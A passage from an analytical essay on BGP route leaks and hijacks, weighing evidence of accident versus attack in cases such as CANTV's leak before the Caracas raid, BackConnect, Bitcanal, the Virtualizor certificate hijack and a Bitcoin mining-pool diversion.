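In *Radar #16*, Helton (2026) checked the routes of CANTV (AS8048), the state-owned telephone and internet company, because of two official remarks. General John D. Caine had told a press conference that the United States used effects from its cyber and space commands to clear the way for the raid, and another official remark credited the darkness in Caracas to "a certain expertise that we have". Helton found that Cloudflare Radar had reported a route leak involving the company at 15:40 UTC on 2 January.

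Radar didn't list the prefixes, so Helton extracted them from the RIPE RIS archive. There were eight, all from one block belonging to Dayco Telecom (AS21980), a hosting company in Caracas. The names registered for some of the addresses pointed to banks, internet providers and email servers. Helton argued that anyone who controls a network on the path to such machines, even for a few hours, could in theory collect a lot of intelligence.

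Helton's newsletter included caveats that a summary might omit. Helton acknowledged that routing anomalies happen frequently and said it was unclear what some of the other irregularities meant. Helton also noticed that CANTV had repeated its own number many times in the path, which didn't fit the theory because it should have driven traffic away. "Perhaps that was the goal?" Helton wondered, before concluding that there had "undoubtedly" been "some BGP shenanigans".

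A typical path in the records, with repetitions removed, was "52320 8048 23520 1299 269832 21980". AS52320 is GlobeNet, a Colombian carrier. Both GlobeNet and AS23520 sell CANTV (AS8048) its connection. On this path, GlobeNet would send traffic for Dayco (AS21980) to CANTV, which would send it to AS23520, and it would reach Dayco through two more networks. CANTV had passed a route from one provider to another, which is a Type 1 leak. In some messages, Sparkle (AS6762), an Italian carrier, appeared in place of AS23520.

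Dayco was the correct origin in every path, so a full check of route origins would have found nothing wrong. The fact that Sparkle did not fully check them, one of Helton's grounds for suspicion, is therefore irrelevant.

### Cloudflare's explanation

Herdes responded to the newsletter in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, written for Cloudflare. Herdes thought a mundane cause was more likely, though impossible to prove, and proposed a specific one.

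CANTV is a provider of Dayco. It normally learns Dayco's routes directly from Dayco, and it should announce them to GlobeNet so that the outside world can reach Dayco. Suppose CANTV's filter towards GlobeNet checks only whether a prefix is on a list of customers' prefixes. This works while the direct route exists. If the direct route disappears, CANTV's router falls back on an indirect route to Dayco, learned from Sparkle or AS23520. The prefix is still on the list, so the filter lets the indirect route out to GlobeNet, and CANTV leaks it without anyone taking any action. To prevent this, the filter would also have to check where the route came from, for example by looking for a tag that CANTV attaches to routes it receives directly from customers.

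The mechanism that Herdes proposed has a fairly high base rate. Mahajan and colleagues had described the same fault in 2002. It accounted for 46 of the 211 leaks that operators confirmed as mistakes (22%), more than any other cause the researchers could identify. Many of the operators hadn't known that their filters worked this way during a failure, and they corrected them when the researchers pointed it out.

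Herdes' best evidence is CANTV's history of leaks. Radar had reported eleven by its network, AS8048, since the beginning of December, and Herdes found many in the previous two months that looked just like this one. An investigator can use that history to estimate how surprising the coincidence was.

### How big a coincidence?

Eleven events in about 37 days is an average of 0.3 a day. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one in any given 24 hours is 1 − e^(−11/37), or about 26%. A leak by CANTV on the day before the raid therefore had about a one-in-four chance of happening by coincidence.

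But the events probably weren't independent. Herdes writes that the leaks of 2 January came in separate announcements about an hour apart, between 15:30 and 17:45. If the eleven include those, perhaps three of them belong to the day in question and shouldn't count towards the background rate. That leaves eight in 36 days, and a probability of 20%. The other eight may also have come in bursts, which would make a leak on any particular day less likely because the same number of events would cover fewer days. If they fell on only four days, CANTV leaked on 4 days out of 36, or 11%.

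The figure goes back up because nobody chose the 24 hours before the raid in advance. A leak on 1 January or during the raid would have looked just as suspicious, and over a three-day window the probability rises to 59% with independent events and about 30% with four bursts. Helton also checked the number of announcements and the amount of address space that CANTV announced, and reported irregularities in both, but checking more measurements makes it more likely that at least one will look odd.

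These percentages estimate how often CANTV would leak on such a day if nobody were attacking, not the probability that the leak was innocent. Bayes' rule also needs the probability of such a leak if there was an attack on CANTV's routing. Nobody knows that probability, but it can't be more than 100%. So the leak can multiply the odds of an attack by at most about 4 (100 divided by 26), or about 9 if CANTV leaked on only 11% of days.

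The resulting probability depends on the starting one. The official remarks about cyber operations are a good reason to start higher than for an ordinary leak, and Helton was right to take them seriously. Suppose they justified starting with a 1 in 20 chance, another invented figure, that the Americans had tampered with CANTV's routes. The leak would then raise the probability to at most 17%, or 32% with the larger multiplier. Either result would justify a closer look at the records.

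### Ephemeral leaks

Madory took that closer look in May. He thinks many of the leaks on Cloudflare Radar, and perhaps most, are "ephemeral leaks", his term for leaks that last only a moment while routers adjust to a change.

Some route leaks arise because news of a lost route spreads unevenly. When a router loses its best route to a prefix, it switches to the next best one it has stored and announces that to its neighbours. The replacement may depend on the same broken connection, in which case the router soon loses it too and tries another. Engineers call this path hunting. The loss of one route can set off a burst of announcements, about ten times as many as withdrawals, as routers work through paths they would never normally use. Some of these announcements break the valley-free rule because a filter is too loose. On 31 March 2026, for example, Radar reported a leak of a prefix that was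 disappearing from the internet. From one vantage point, the leaked path appeared twice, and each time another path replaced it in less than a second.

Madory then examined the leak Helton had noticed. He followed one of Dayco's prefixes, 200.74.226.0/24, through the routes GlobeNet chose. The table below omits CANTV's repetitions.

| Time (UTC) | GlobeNet's route to Dayco | What it means |
|---|---|---|
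| 15:35:39.90 | 52320 8048 23520 174 269832 21980 | A leak through CANTV already exists |
| 15:36:09.37 | 52320 8048 23520 6762 6461 269832 21980 | The leaked path gets longer as routes fail |
| 15:36:28.54 | 52320 6461 174 269832 21980 | GlobeNet tries a path without CANTV |
| 15:36:51.72 | None (withdrawal) | GlobeNet has no route to Dayco |
| 15:40:19.44 | 52320 1299 269832 21980 | The prefix returns, on a path without CANTV |
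| 15:40:19.71 | 52320 8048 6762 1299 269832 21980 | The leak that Radar reported |
| 15:40:49.57 | 52320 8048 23520 1299 269832 21980 | The older leak comes back |

The reported leak lasted 30 seconds and appeared while Dayco's prefix was recovering from a brief outage. It was a variant of a leak that was there before the outage and came back after it. The only difference was that CANTV's route ran through Sparkle instead of AS23520.

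Madory adds to Herdes' explanation of why CANTV leaked at all by explaining why an alarm went off at 15:40. The alarm went off when an existing fault became briefly unstable, so we can infer little from its timing about when the diversion began or whether anyone started it on purpose. Madory also found another short outage of the same prefix at 16:31, which fits Herdes' guess that network trouble caused the hourly repetitions.

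Madory's sequence also weakens the estimate of the coincidence, because the eleven events are alarms, not separate faults. A leak can continue between alarms without triggering a new one. If CANTV had been leaking Dayco's routes for days, anyone who checked the raw records for 2 January would almost certainly have found a leak. But Madory traces the older leak back only to the start of the hour, so its true duration is unknown.

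The word "ephemeral" could mislead here because it describes only the 30-second variant, not the older leak around it. GlobeNet chose a path through CANTV before and after the outage, so some of its traffic for Dayco may well have taken the detour for longer than the alarm indicates.

### Prepending, position and timing

Herdes gave three further reasons to doubt an attack, and Madory's sequence helps to test them.

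The heavy prepending is the most persuasive evidence of an accident. CANTV's number appears nine times in a row in the leaked paths (Helton counted ten), and Herdes asked why anyone who wanted to intercept traffic would make the route less attractive. The argument is sound for distant networks, which often choose routes by length, but weaker for GlobeNet. At 15:40:19.44 GlobeNet had a path of four entries, and about a quarter of a second later it switched to one of 14 entries through CANTV, probably because networks usually prefer a paying customer's routes. An attacker who wanted only the traffic from GlobeNet would therefore have got it despite the prepending. An intruder might also have left CANTV's usual settings alone to avoid attention. Still, most attackers would want more than GlobeNet's traffic, so the prepending counts in favour of an accident.

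Herdes also asked why CANTV would need a leak to intercept Dayco's traffic when it was already Dayco's provider. CANTV probably carried only part of that traffic. Only 9.9% of the 1,813 routers in the data Herdes consulted recorded a direct link between the two companies, which suggests that much of the world reached Dayco by other routes. A leak could have given CANTV GlobeNet's share as well. Herdes's objection is stronger against the theory that an American intruder was inside CANTV's network, because the intruder could have copied whatever traffic CANTV already carried without changing any routes or leaving a trace in a public archive.

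The timing is the weakest of Herdes' reasons. The leak came about 14 hours before the first explosions, which counts against any direct role in the blackout. But Helton's theory was about gathering intelligence, which spies would want before the raid.

CANTV's history of similar leaks is the strongest reason to think this one was an accident, particularly when combined with the filter fault that Herdes proposed. Together they explain why the leak occurred, why it resembled earlier ones and why it accompanied short outages, even if nobody did anything on 2 January.

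### What nobody has proved

Herdes inferred the filter fault from outside CANTV, writing that the company "may have" configured its exports too loosely. Only CANTV's router settings could confirm this. If the fault existed, CANTV should have leaked other customers' routes in the same way whenever their direct connections failed. Researchers could check this in the public archives by comparing each earlier leak with the state of the customer's direct route at the time.

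It is also unknown how much traffic followed the route that GlobeNet chose, or whether anybody copied it on the way.

Measurements made during the raid are also inconclusive. Peirano, Faria and Acosta (2026), in *How Did the Internet Respond in Venezuela on 3 January?*, found that only one of 42 volunteer-hosted measurement devices in the country lost its connection because of the attack, and only briefly. The number of Venezuelan IPv4 prefixes visible worldwide fell from 2,388 on 1 January to a low of 2,354 on 3 January. These results are good evidence against a widespread attack on the country's routing, but hardly evidence against eavesdropping, since a competent eavesdropper forwards the traffic and keeps everyone online.

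An accidental leak by CANTV would not rule out an American cyber operation against Venezuela's networks, so Helton's question about what the Americans did to those networks remains open. General Caine had said that Cyber Command took part in the raid, and its work may have involved systems that never appear in routing archives.

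## Signs of error and of intent in the routing record

A base rate is only a starting point. In the Venezuelan case, the most persuasive sign of error in the routing record was CANTV's heavy prepending. Prepending makes a route less attractive, and an attacker would normally want the opposite. Other details can also help separate accidents from attacks, but the main ones all have exceptions.

| Sign | Suggests an error | Suggests intent | Exception |
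|---|---|---|---|
| Number and choice of prefixes | Thousands at once, with no common victim | A few, all useful to a thief or spy | A domestic order to block one website |
| Resemblance to the announcer's own prefix or AS number | One keystroke apart | No resemblance to anything the announcer holds | An attacker who holds a look-alike block |
| Small AS number at the end of the path | The true holder's number comes just before it | The small number has no such neighbour | A forger could copy the pattern |
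| Duration | Ends when the operator notices | Lasts as long as some purpose needs | Harmless typos can last for years |
| Recurrence | The same fault under the same conditions | New, unrelated victims, even after complaints | Firms that announce customers' prefixes by consent |
| More-specific prefix | Fits a block or an internal route that escaped | Overrides the victim's own route | Common in both accidents and attacks |
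| Forged path | One wrong digit in a real path | Invented links that imitate the victim's real connections | Software that rewrites routes |
| Attractiveness of the route | Heavy prepending | A short path or a smaller block | Carriers prefer a customer's route, however long |

### How many prefixes, and whose

A very large number of prefixes is good evidence of an accident, but a small number is weak evidence of an attack. *Classification of BGP Route Leaks (RFC 7908)*, a post on the networking blog ipSpace, offers rules of thumb for incidents in which a network announces other people's addresses as its own. Hundreds of thousands of prefixes probably mean that a router copied its routes into another protocol and back. Dozens or hundreds of small blocks from different networks suggest that someone was carelessly splitting prefixes. A handful could be a malicious hijack, or a manual entry that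 was meant to be temporary and leaked to other networks, like Pakistan Telecom's route for YouTube.

Some cases fit none of these patterns. In April 2018 an obscure network, AS267286, announced the same 28 prefixes in five waves. Sixteen were /8s, which together made up 6.25% of all IPv4 addresses. But some of the others were much smaller and belonged to companies such as Equinix and Incapsula. Qrator's *BGP hijacks* calls the announcements completely illegitimate but leaves open whether they were a mistake. The /8s look like a mistake, because genuine routes are nearly always more specific and would override them.

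A close resemblance between the announced addresses and the announcer's own is much better evidence of error. In May 2016 AS203959 announced 191.86.129.0/24, which lay inside a block that another network was announcing. Its own prefix was 191.96.129.0/24, so somebody had typed 8 for 9. Cho, Fontugne and colleagues use this as their example of a typo in *BGP hijacking classification* (2019). Mistyping one's own prefix can easily produce an address one digit away, and an attacker would have no particular reason to choose such a target.

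AS203959 belonged to BackConnect, the security company that admitted a deliberate hijack four months later. *BackConnect's Suspicious BGP Hijacks* (Madory, 2016) shows that the company had also hijacked a competitor, Staminus, that February, and that it announced more than 13,000 routes on 28 May in an apparent leak. Within seven months, this small network produced a typo, a probable leak and at least two deliberate hijacks. Its reputation is a reason to examine any new incident more closely, but not to treat a typing error as an attack.

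### Wrong numbers in the path

Operators also mistype AS numbers, often while prepending. An operator who wants three repetitions may have to write out the network's number three times, and some type a 3 instead. The router then adds AS3, which belongs to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). David and Shavitt (2023), in *BGP Typo*, found that from late 2016 to early 2020 MIT appeared to originate addresses that belonged to PT. Bali Ning, a small Indonesian provider. The path ended in "18351 131758 3". Bali Ning's own number, 131758, comes just before the 3, so Bali Ning itself was passing on the route that looked like a hijack of its addresses.

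A dropped digit can make a routing error look malicious. In November 2017 the US Air Force (AS385) appeared to be carrying traffic for the Rochester Institute of Technology. The institute's AS number is 4385, and David and Shavitt concluded that someone had left out the 4 in one repetition of the number.

A link that doesn't exist is therefore not enough to prove forgery. A false path is stronger evidence when it contains several correct details that nobody would add by accident. In the last stage of the Staminus hijack, BackConnect announced a path that ran through two carriers and ended at Staminus. Madory points out that the carriers, GTT and Telia, really were Staminus's providers. His slides give one of the AS numbers in the path as 1229, whereas Telia's is 1299, so the forger may have mistyped it.

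KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security news site that investigated BackConnect with Madory, counted at least 17 possible hijacks by the company, five of them with forged records. Madory considered the forgeries the strongest sign of malice. BackConnect's chief executive blamed them on the previous owner. The previous owner replied that a remaining executive had also been able to control the company's routes, so it was unclear who had forged the records.

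Software can also forge a path without anyone intending to deceive. Some networks run route optimisers, programs that split prefixes into smaller blocks to steer the network's own traffic, and the invented routes sometimes leak to other networks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (2026) reproduces a NANOG discussion of one such case. A participant wrote that the announcements "definitely count as BGP hijacks" because their path was fabricated, but the likely source was an optimiser in another company's network.

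### Duration, repetition and pull

A mistake that causes no trouble can go unnoticed for a long time, although many in the 2002 survey of operators were brief. In 2018 a Brazilian provider, FaleMais, announced 128.255.192.0/22, which belonged to the University of Iowa. FaleMais held 138.255.192.0/22, so this was probably another one-digit typo. Evens (2018), replying to the university's complaint on the NANOG list, traced the route back to 22 February. It disappeared on 20 March, nearly four weeks later.

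David and Shavitt estimate that the typos they studied lasted five months on average. They took one snapshot of the routing tables a month and found that roughly 80% of the typos in one snapshot remained in the next, which gives an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 months. The true average must be lower, because monthly snapshots miss most typos that last only hours or days. Even so, their data show that a long-lived false route can be accidental.

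A very short hijack can be more suspicious than a longer one. Madory told KrebsOnSecurity that someone who hijacks addresses to gather intelligence may need them for only a few minutes. He contrasted this with companies that protect customers against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with junk traffic. With the customer's consent, such a company announces the customer's addresses, filters out the junk and forwards the rest. It needs to attract traffic from everywhere, often for hours, and the customer usually stops announcing the addresses at about the same time. If both networks keep announcing them, consent is less likely. Duration is therefore hard to interpret unless an investigator can compare it with the time a suspected purpose would require.

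CANTV's repeated leaks suggested a standing fault because they resembled one another. Error is a less convincing explanation when a network keeps announcing addresses that belong to new, unrelated holders, since one faulty filter would not normally produce such a series.

More-specific prefixes are poor evidence of intent, even though they are an attacker's most powerful tool. Pakistan Telecom's route, BackConnect's typo and FaleMais's typo were all more specific than the victims' routes. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 sample of 110 hijacks, 91 used more-specific prefixes and 67 showed signs of ordinary route engineering, so at least 48 did both.

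### Training a classifier on 70 events

Cho and colleagues tried to automate some of these judgements by sorting hijacks into four categories. They conjectured that typos and prepending mistakes point to human error, while changes of origin and forged paths may point to malice.

They first collected 70 labelled events from 2008 to 2018. Half came from the blog of Dyn, the monitoring company where Madory worked, and Dyn's experts had checked them by hand. The rest were alarms from BGPMon, a monitoring service, which the researchers themselves labelled as typos or prepending mistakes. The final set had 21 typos, 15 prepending mistakes, 16 changes of origin and 18 forged paths.

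For each event they then calculated five features:

- **Dips in the path.** Each network has a score for how many of the internet's paths run through it. On a normal path the score rises towards the big carriers in the middle and then falls. A small network between two big ones causes a dip, which may mean that it has inserted itself.
- **Change in dependence.** The researchers listed the three networks that the origin relied on most before the event and compared them with the top three during it. A forged path can suddenly put a stranger on the list.
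- **Edit distance.** This is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the hijacked prefix into one of the hijacker's own, or one AS number into the other. BackConnect's typo has a distance of 1.
- **Failed prepending.** The feature checks whether the new origin has a small number and the supposed victim comes right before it, and gives more weight to numbers of repetitions that operators often use.
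- **Conflicting origins.** This records whether two networks announced the same prefix at once.

Both forgery and mistakes can cause these dips. In the invented network of the first section, Mill's forgotten filter would cause one by putting a factory between two large carriers.

Finally, the researchers trained a random forest, which takes the majority vote of many decision trees that each classify an event through a series of tests on the data. They trained it on 69 events and used it to predict the class of the one left out, repeating this for all 70. It classified 67 correctly, or 95.71%. This figure measures how well the forest reproduced the four labels, none of which recorded intent, so it does not show how often the forest could recognise an attack.

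Cho and colleagues also ran the forest on 2,418 BGPMon alarms from May 2018 to February 2019. Their paper gives two different sets of results.

| Class | Share in the abstract and conclusion | Share in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 4% | 4% |
| Prepending mistake | 1% | 2% |
| Forged path | 2% | 5% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is large for forged paths, since 2% would be about 48 alarms and 5% about 121. Either way, the forest left roughly nine in ten alarms classed as simple changes of origin. That class covers everything from theft to a customer moving to a new provider, so most of the alarms remained unexplained.

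A smaller sample supports the warning about links that don't exist. In January 2019 the researchers found 40 events in which two networks appeared next to each other in a path for the first time. The classifier labeled 30% of them as typos and 20% as forged paths.

### Could an attacker fake a typo?

Cho and colleagues considered whether a hijacker could fool the forest by making an attack look like a typo, and concluded that the probability was negligible. They counted the ways to change the address 1.1.1.1 with a single edit:

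```
80 insertions + 12 deletions + 60 substitutions + 8 swaps = 160

160 / 2^32 = 0.0000000373
```

There are 2^32 possible IPv4 addresses, so this is roughly the chance that a victim picked at random would resemble one particular address of the hijacker's. The sum is useful because it shows that an attacker who isn't faking anything will rarely look like a bad typist. (The chance is higher for a network with thousands of prefixes, since the victim could resemble any of them.)

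The calculation does not show that a typo is hard to fake, because someone faking one doesn't pick addresses at random. A spammer who needs somebody else's addresses, and doesn't care whose, could choose a victim whose addresses resemble the spammer's own. An attacker with a specific victim would need to hold a block that resembles the victim's. The calculation assumes that attackers can't choose which addresses they hold, but networks buy, lease and reassign addresses. Changing one digit of 191.86.129.0/24 gives 54 other valid /24s, and holding any one of them would let an attacker claim a typo.

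BackConnect's own addresses may have changed hands in this way. In the 2016 NANOG thread *"Defensive" BGP hijacking?*, a contributor suspected that someone had reallocated several prefixes to the company, apparently including 191.96.128.0/24, which is next to the block in the typo. Nothing suggests that BackConnect acquired its addresses to stage a mistake. But an investigator who finds a perfect typo should check when the network obtained the block resembling the victim's, because a block held for years supports the innocent explanation much better than one obtained the week before.

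### Judging a network by its history

A single event offers few clues, so Testart, Richter and colleagues, in *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers* (2019), studied how networks behaved over five years. They searched the NANOG mailing list from that period and found 23 networks that operators had repeatedly accused of hijacking. They compared these with 217 networks they considered legitimate, most of which had joined an initiative to improve routing security.

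Between 2014 and 2018, the accused networks announced a prefix for a median of 27 days, compared with 264 days for the legitimate ones. Many of the accused networks temporarily disappeared from the internet. They also tended to use addresses from several of the world's five regional registries, whereas most legitimate networks used addresses mainly from one.

Testart and colleagues turned such differences into 52 features and trained a large set of decision trees on them. When tested on networks left out of the training samples, the trees flagged all 23 accused networks and six legitimate ones. Precision, the share of flagged networks that were on the accused list, was therefore 79.3% (23 of 29). Two of the six legitimate networks flagged belonged to Verisign, which sells DDoS protection.

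The researchers then applied the trees to 19,103 networks that had each announced at least ten prefixes, and the trees flagged 934. Many of these had innocent explanations:

- 114 were private AS numbers, which are reserved for internal use and probably escaped through misconfiguration.
- Nine were the single-digit AS numbers, most likely because of failed prepending. The company registered as AS5 had closed 20 years earlier, but other people's typing errors kept bringing its number back.
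- 18 belonged to DDoS-protection firms, which announce their customers' prefixes by consent.

The 79.3% precision can't apply to the 934, because nearly a tenth of the labelled networks were accused hijackers, whereas Testart and colleagues guess that fewer than 1% of all networks behave this way. If the share were 1%, the 19,103 networks would include about 191 hijackers. If the trees flagged all of those and 6 in every 217 of the others, they would produce about 523 false alarms, and only about 27% of the flagged networks would be hijackers.

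The list is still informative. After removing the three innocent groups, the researchers found 10.6% of the remaining 793 networks on a blacklist of networks run by spammers, criminals and hijackers, compared with 1.1% of the networks that the trees did not flag. They warn operators not to use the results to block networks automatically. The method covers only false origins, so it would miss a hijacker who forges paths but keeps the true origin.

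### Bitcanal

Bitcanal, a Portuguese web-hosting firm, is the most striking known hijacker that Testart and colleagues describe. Its most active network, AS197426, announced four prefixes in January 2014, almost 50 by October and about 300 at its peak in 2016. It announced 1,495 different prefixes over four years, and at its busiest it changed the set two or three times a day.

Bitcanal's hijacks were public knowledge for most of that time. Blog posts described them in September 2014 and January 2015. DE-CIX, a German exchange where networks connect to each other, expelled the company in 2017. On 25 June 2018, a message to NANOG listed more hijacks and called on the carriers Cogent, GTT and Level3, which still connected Bitcanal to the internet, to act. GTT and Cogent soon cut it off. Bitcanal moved to other European carriers, which dropped it within days, and it lost its last connection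 on 9 July.

Some of the 1,495 prefixes may have belonged to paying customers, and any one of the hijacks could have been a mistake, but the whole series could hardly have been accidental. The addresses that Bitcanal took in 2014 belonged to many different organisations and were not in use, which made them useful to anyone who wanted to borrow addresses unnoticed. The company's response to exposure is stronger evidence of intent. A careless operator has good reason to fix a filter after a public complaint, but Bitcanal went on to announce about six times as many prefixes as it had in October 2014, and looked for new carriers when the old ones left.

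### The 2024 reproduction

Jaw, Müller and colleagues, in *Serial BGP Hijackers* (2024), repeated the study with one snapshot of the routing tables a day instead of one every five minutes. They saw the same broad differences between the two groups. Their classifier had a precision of 97% but found only 75% of the accused networks. It flagged 766 of 10,622 networks over the years 2019 to 2023, and 279 of the 766 had also been on the 2019 list, which the researchers call reasonable agreement. Some turnover is natural because the two lists cover different years, but it is hard to tell how much came from changes in behaviour rather than changes in method.

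They also followed up the original 23. Nine were still active at the end of 2022, and their median number of prefixes announced per day had risen from 30 to 131. Eight AS numbers had lapsed and then gone to a new or returning holder, four had lapsed for good, and two remained registered but silent. Jaw and colleagues suggest that other operators may have let the nine survivors' hijacking go unpunished, or that these networks may have been badly run in the past and since improved. If the second explanation is right for some of them, those networks were mislabelled as hijackers.

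AS19529 shows how the evidence for such a label can weaken. The 2019 classifier flagged it, and Testart and colleagues found apparent confirmation in a complaint from an institution that said its addresses had been hijacked. Jaw and colleagues later found that 41.6% of its prefixes overlapped with those of three other networks, and that it had a customer-provider relationship with all three. APNIC's *Serial BGP hijackers* (2024), a summary by the same team, mentions such a relationship with only one of them. Providers sometimes announce their customers' addresses, so part of the overlap may have been by agreement. The complaint still counts against AS19529, but the conflicting announcements are weaker evidence than they seemed.

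### Hijacks that monitors barely see

The spread of origin validation has since made false routes harder to observe. In the invented network, Village's traffic was diverted even though its own table showed only the genuine route. Chen and colleagues looked for real cases of this hidden diversion and found 110 in the first two months of 2025. More than 40% were visible from only one contributing router, and removing 20 routers at random hid 22% on average.

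In 2016, Madory told KrebsOnSecurity that a hijacker gathering intelligence might limit how many networks received the false route, to avoid attention. A route that reaches few networks is now much less suspicious, because filters stop careless announcements as well as hostile ones.

Chen and colleagues divided the 110 incidents by looking for innocent explanations, such as a business relationship between the two networks, similar company names or a private AS number. They attributed 67 to bad practice and called the other 43 "risky" because they found no innocent explanation. The label did not require evidence of an attack. In one risky case, a foreign network announced a /24 from inside a block belonging to SingNet throughout the two months. The researchers reported it on 10 February to an operator that promised to investigate. Either an attacker or somebody who had forgotten about the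 route might have kept it up for that long. The researchers classed 14 of the 17 incidents that lasted more than 30 days as bad practice.

More sophisticated software doesn't remove this uncertainty. In *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?*, Giaconia, Tran and colleagues (2025) argue that outsiders can't be certain whether a route is false or a genuine change, and show that an attacker can mislead detectors that learn from public data.

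### Where the labels come from

To learn to recognise intent, a classifier needs examples of hijacks that someone has already judged intentional. Cho and colleagues labelled BGPMon alarms as likely typos partly because the prefixes resembled the announcer's own. They then gave their random forest a feature that measures the same resemblance, so it could be expected to reproduce their labels. They also required a likely typo's route to disappear quickly, which would have excluded FaleMais's four-week typo.

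The labels for the 23 serial hijackers have a similar problem. Operators accused these networks because they had repeatedly announced other people's addresses, and Testart and colleagues trained their tree-based classifier to recognise networks that announce prefixes briefly and in conflict with others. Jaw and colleagues reused the same 23 networks. They acknowledged that they couldn't be sure of malice, but reasoned that hundreds of hijacks by one network over several years strongly suggest it. That reasoning is sensible for Bitcanal, but a classifier trained on labels that assume malice can't provide independent evidence of it.

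*The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* uses language models to extract far more incidents from operators' mailing lists. This should help with the shortage of examples, but the labels still depend on what operators believed. The paper gives the suspected route optimiser case as an example of a path hijack, a label that correctly describes the route but does not indicate motive.

The most serious gap concerns attackers who make their hijacks look accidental. Experts would label these hijacks as mistakes, and a classifier trained on those labels would label similar attacks the same way. Its measured accuracy could still be excellent, because the test data would contain the same errors as the training data. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need cases labeled using evidence from outside the routing record. BackConnect is one such case, because its chief executive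 confirmed both the hijack and the reason for it.

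## Evidence outside the routing record that a hijack was an attack

BackConnect's admission is valuable because few hijackers explain themselves. Investigators usually have to look for other evidence of intent, such as an impostor server that answers the diverted traffic, money that went to the wrong person, a certificate or company name obtained by deceit, or a conviction. A faulty filter can spread almost any route around the world, but it can't by itself produce a fraudulent certificate or a diverted payment. One such piece of evidence can therefore outweigh all the ambiguous signs in the routing archives.

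### A certificate and a malicious update

Softaculous makes Virtualizor, which hosting companies use to manage the virtual servers they rent out. In August 2026 its update server and billing site had addresses in 162.55.80.0/24, part of a /16 that belongs to the German hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner announced only the /16. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), a route for the /24 appeared at 20:57 UTC on 28 August, with a path ending "6204 62390 24940". The last number is Hetzner's, and the one before it belongs to NexonHost, an unrelated hosting company that had no permission to announce the block.

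Anyone watching the routing archives had reason to suspect an attack but could not confirm one. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, points out that the route passed origin validation because it named the right origin and Hetzner's signed record allowed blocks as small as a /24. An outsider could not rule out that Hetzner had found a new provider. The route also kept disappearing and returning, with about 10,600 recorded withdrawals in 33 hours, which looked more like failing equipment than a careful attack.

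The decisive evidence was a server at the hijacked route's destination. A test on the morning of 29 August found it answering for Softaculous's domains and presenting a valid TLS certificate, the credential a browser uses to recognise a website. Softaculous had not requested the certificate. Let's Encrypt, which issued it, first checks from several places on the internet that an applicant controls the domain. Madory explains that a hijack reaching only some of those places would normally fail the check, but this one had spread widely enough for the attacker to pass.

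The certificate covered 26 names across the company's products. Someone had to list those names and apply for the certificate during the hijack, which a routing mistake would not cause. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so outsiders can check the certificate without relying on the victim's account.

The malicious update is even stronger evidence, because somebody had to write it for this particular victim. Softaculous confirmed that a small number of Virtualizor installations had downloaded a package from the attacker's server. The sign of infection was a background service whose name suggested a Java update.

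The base rate hardly matters here, because an accident would almost certainly not involve a fraudulent certificate for 26 of the victim's domains.

None of this evidence identifies the attacker. Softaculous did not name anyone. Madory thinks the route probably started at NexonHost, either because someone had broken in or because a customer exploited weak security.

The motive is also unclear, though an investigator can be nearly certain that a hijack was an attack without knowing its purpose. Hank (2026), writing to a RIPE mailing list a few days later, asked why anyone would put so much effort into an attack with no visible financial gain. *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that customers who paid during the hijack had most likely lost financial data, though it was unclear whether the attackers had tried to collect any. Softaculous replied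 in part that outside payment gateways process its customers' cards. Perhaps the attackers wanted the hosting companies' machines, which would have given them access to many rented servers at once.

### Mining rewards in the wrong account

Financial evidence is easier to interpret. Bitcoin miners run machines that compete for rewards by making vast numbers of guesses, and most miners join a pool, which hands out the work and shares the rewards. In early November 2026, some miners noticed that their machines were running at full speed while their pool's dashboard showed no work arriving.

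*SECURITY ALERT*, published by the pool operator Braiins on 25 November, describes the logs of three such machines in Brazil. Each machine lost its connection and reconnected to the same address. The difficulty of its tasks then rose in steps to 536,870,912. The pool had not sent any miner a value that high in the previous 30 days, so another server must have been setting the tasks.

Braiins then searched for other miners that had disappeared and returned at the same moments. It found 19 episodes in Latin America between 7 and 12 November, one in Brazil on 16 November that somebody had recorded in a packet capture, and four on 20 November, mostly in Europe. Each of those four hit between 1,050 and 1,600 mining sites across hundreds of networks in the same second. Separate faults at the sites are very unlikely to have coincided like that, but a routing accident could have cut them all off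 together.

Two further findings point to an attack. CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026) reports that the holder of the address block confirmed it had never announced the more specific route, which makes it unlikely that a DDoS-protection company was announcing the addresses with the holder's consent. The impostor server also accepted any username and password, handed out real tasks from another large pool, and submitted the results under the attacker's own account there. A misconfigured router might have sent the miners to a dead address, but it would not explain a server set up to collect the proceeds of their work.

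EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) puts the diverted rewards at less than $17,000 and the peak diversion at about one in 550 of all Bitcoin mining attempts. At late-November prices, that peak was worth roughly $2,000 an hour, and no European episode lasted an hour. The evidence of theft is where the rewards went, so the small return doesn't weaken it. Most of the public evidence comes from Braiins' own records, and Braiins has a commercial interest in the story because it offers the encrypted connections it urges miners to adopt.

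The account could also help to identify the thief, because the second pool should know where it sent the money. Identifying the culprit can still be hard, as an older case shows. Virus Bulletin's *$83k in bitcoins 'stolen' through BGP hijack* (2014) reports that Dell SecureWorks researchers uncovered a similar scheme that had earned about $83,000. As in 2026, the miners kept working and received nothing, according to the original research, which Sophos now hosts. The false routes came from a Canadian provider. Virus Bulletin leaves open whether the culprit worked there or had access to its network some other way, while the Internet Society (2014) attributes the hijack to a compromised administrator account.

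Theft can also be the first sign of a hijack. Kentik's *bgp hijacking* describes how, in 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's name servers and sent users of the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet to a copy of it. Some users entered their login details there and lost the contents of their wallets.

### False names and forged letters

Some hijackers want addresses to send spam from or rent out, and have no interest in anyone's traffic. They may never run an impostor website, but they have to persuade a carrier to accept their routes, which can leave paperwork.

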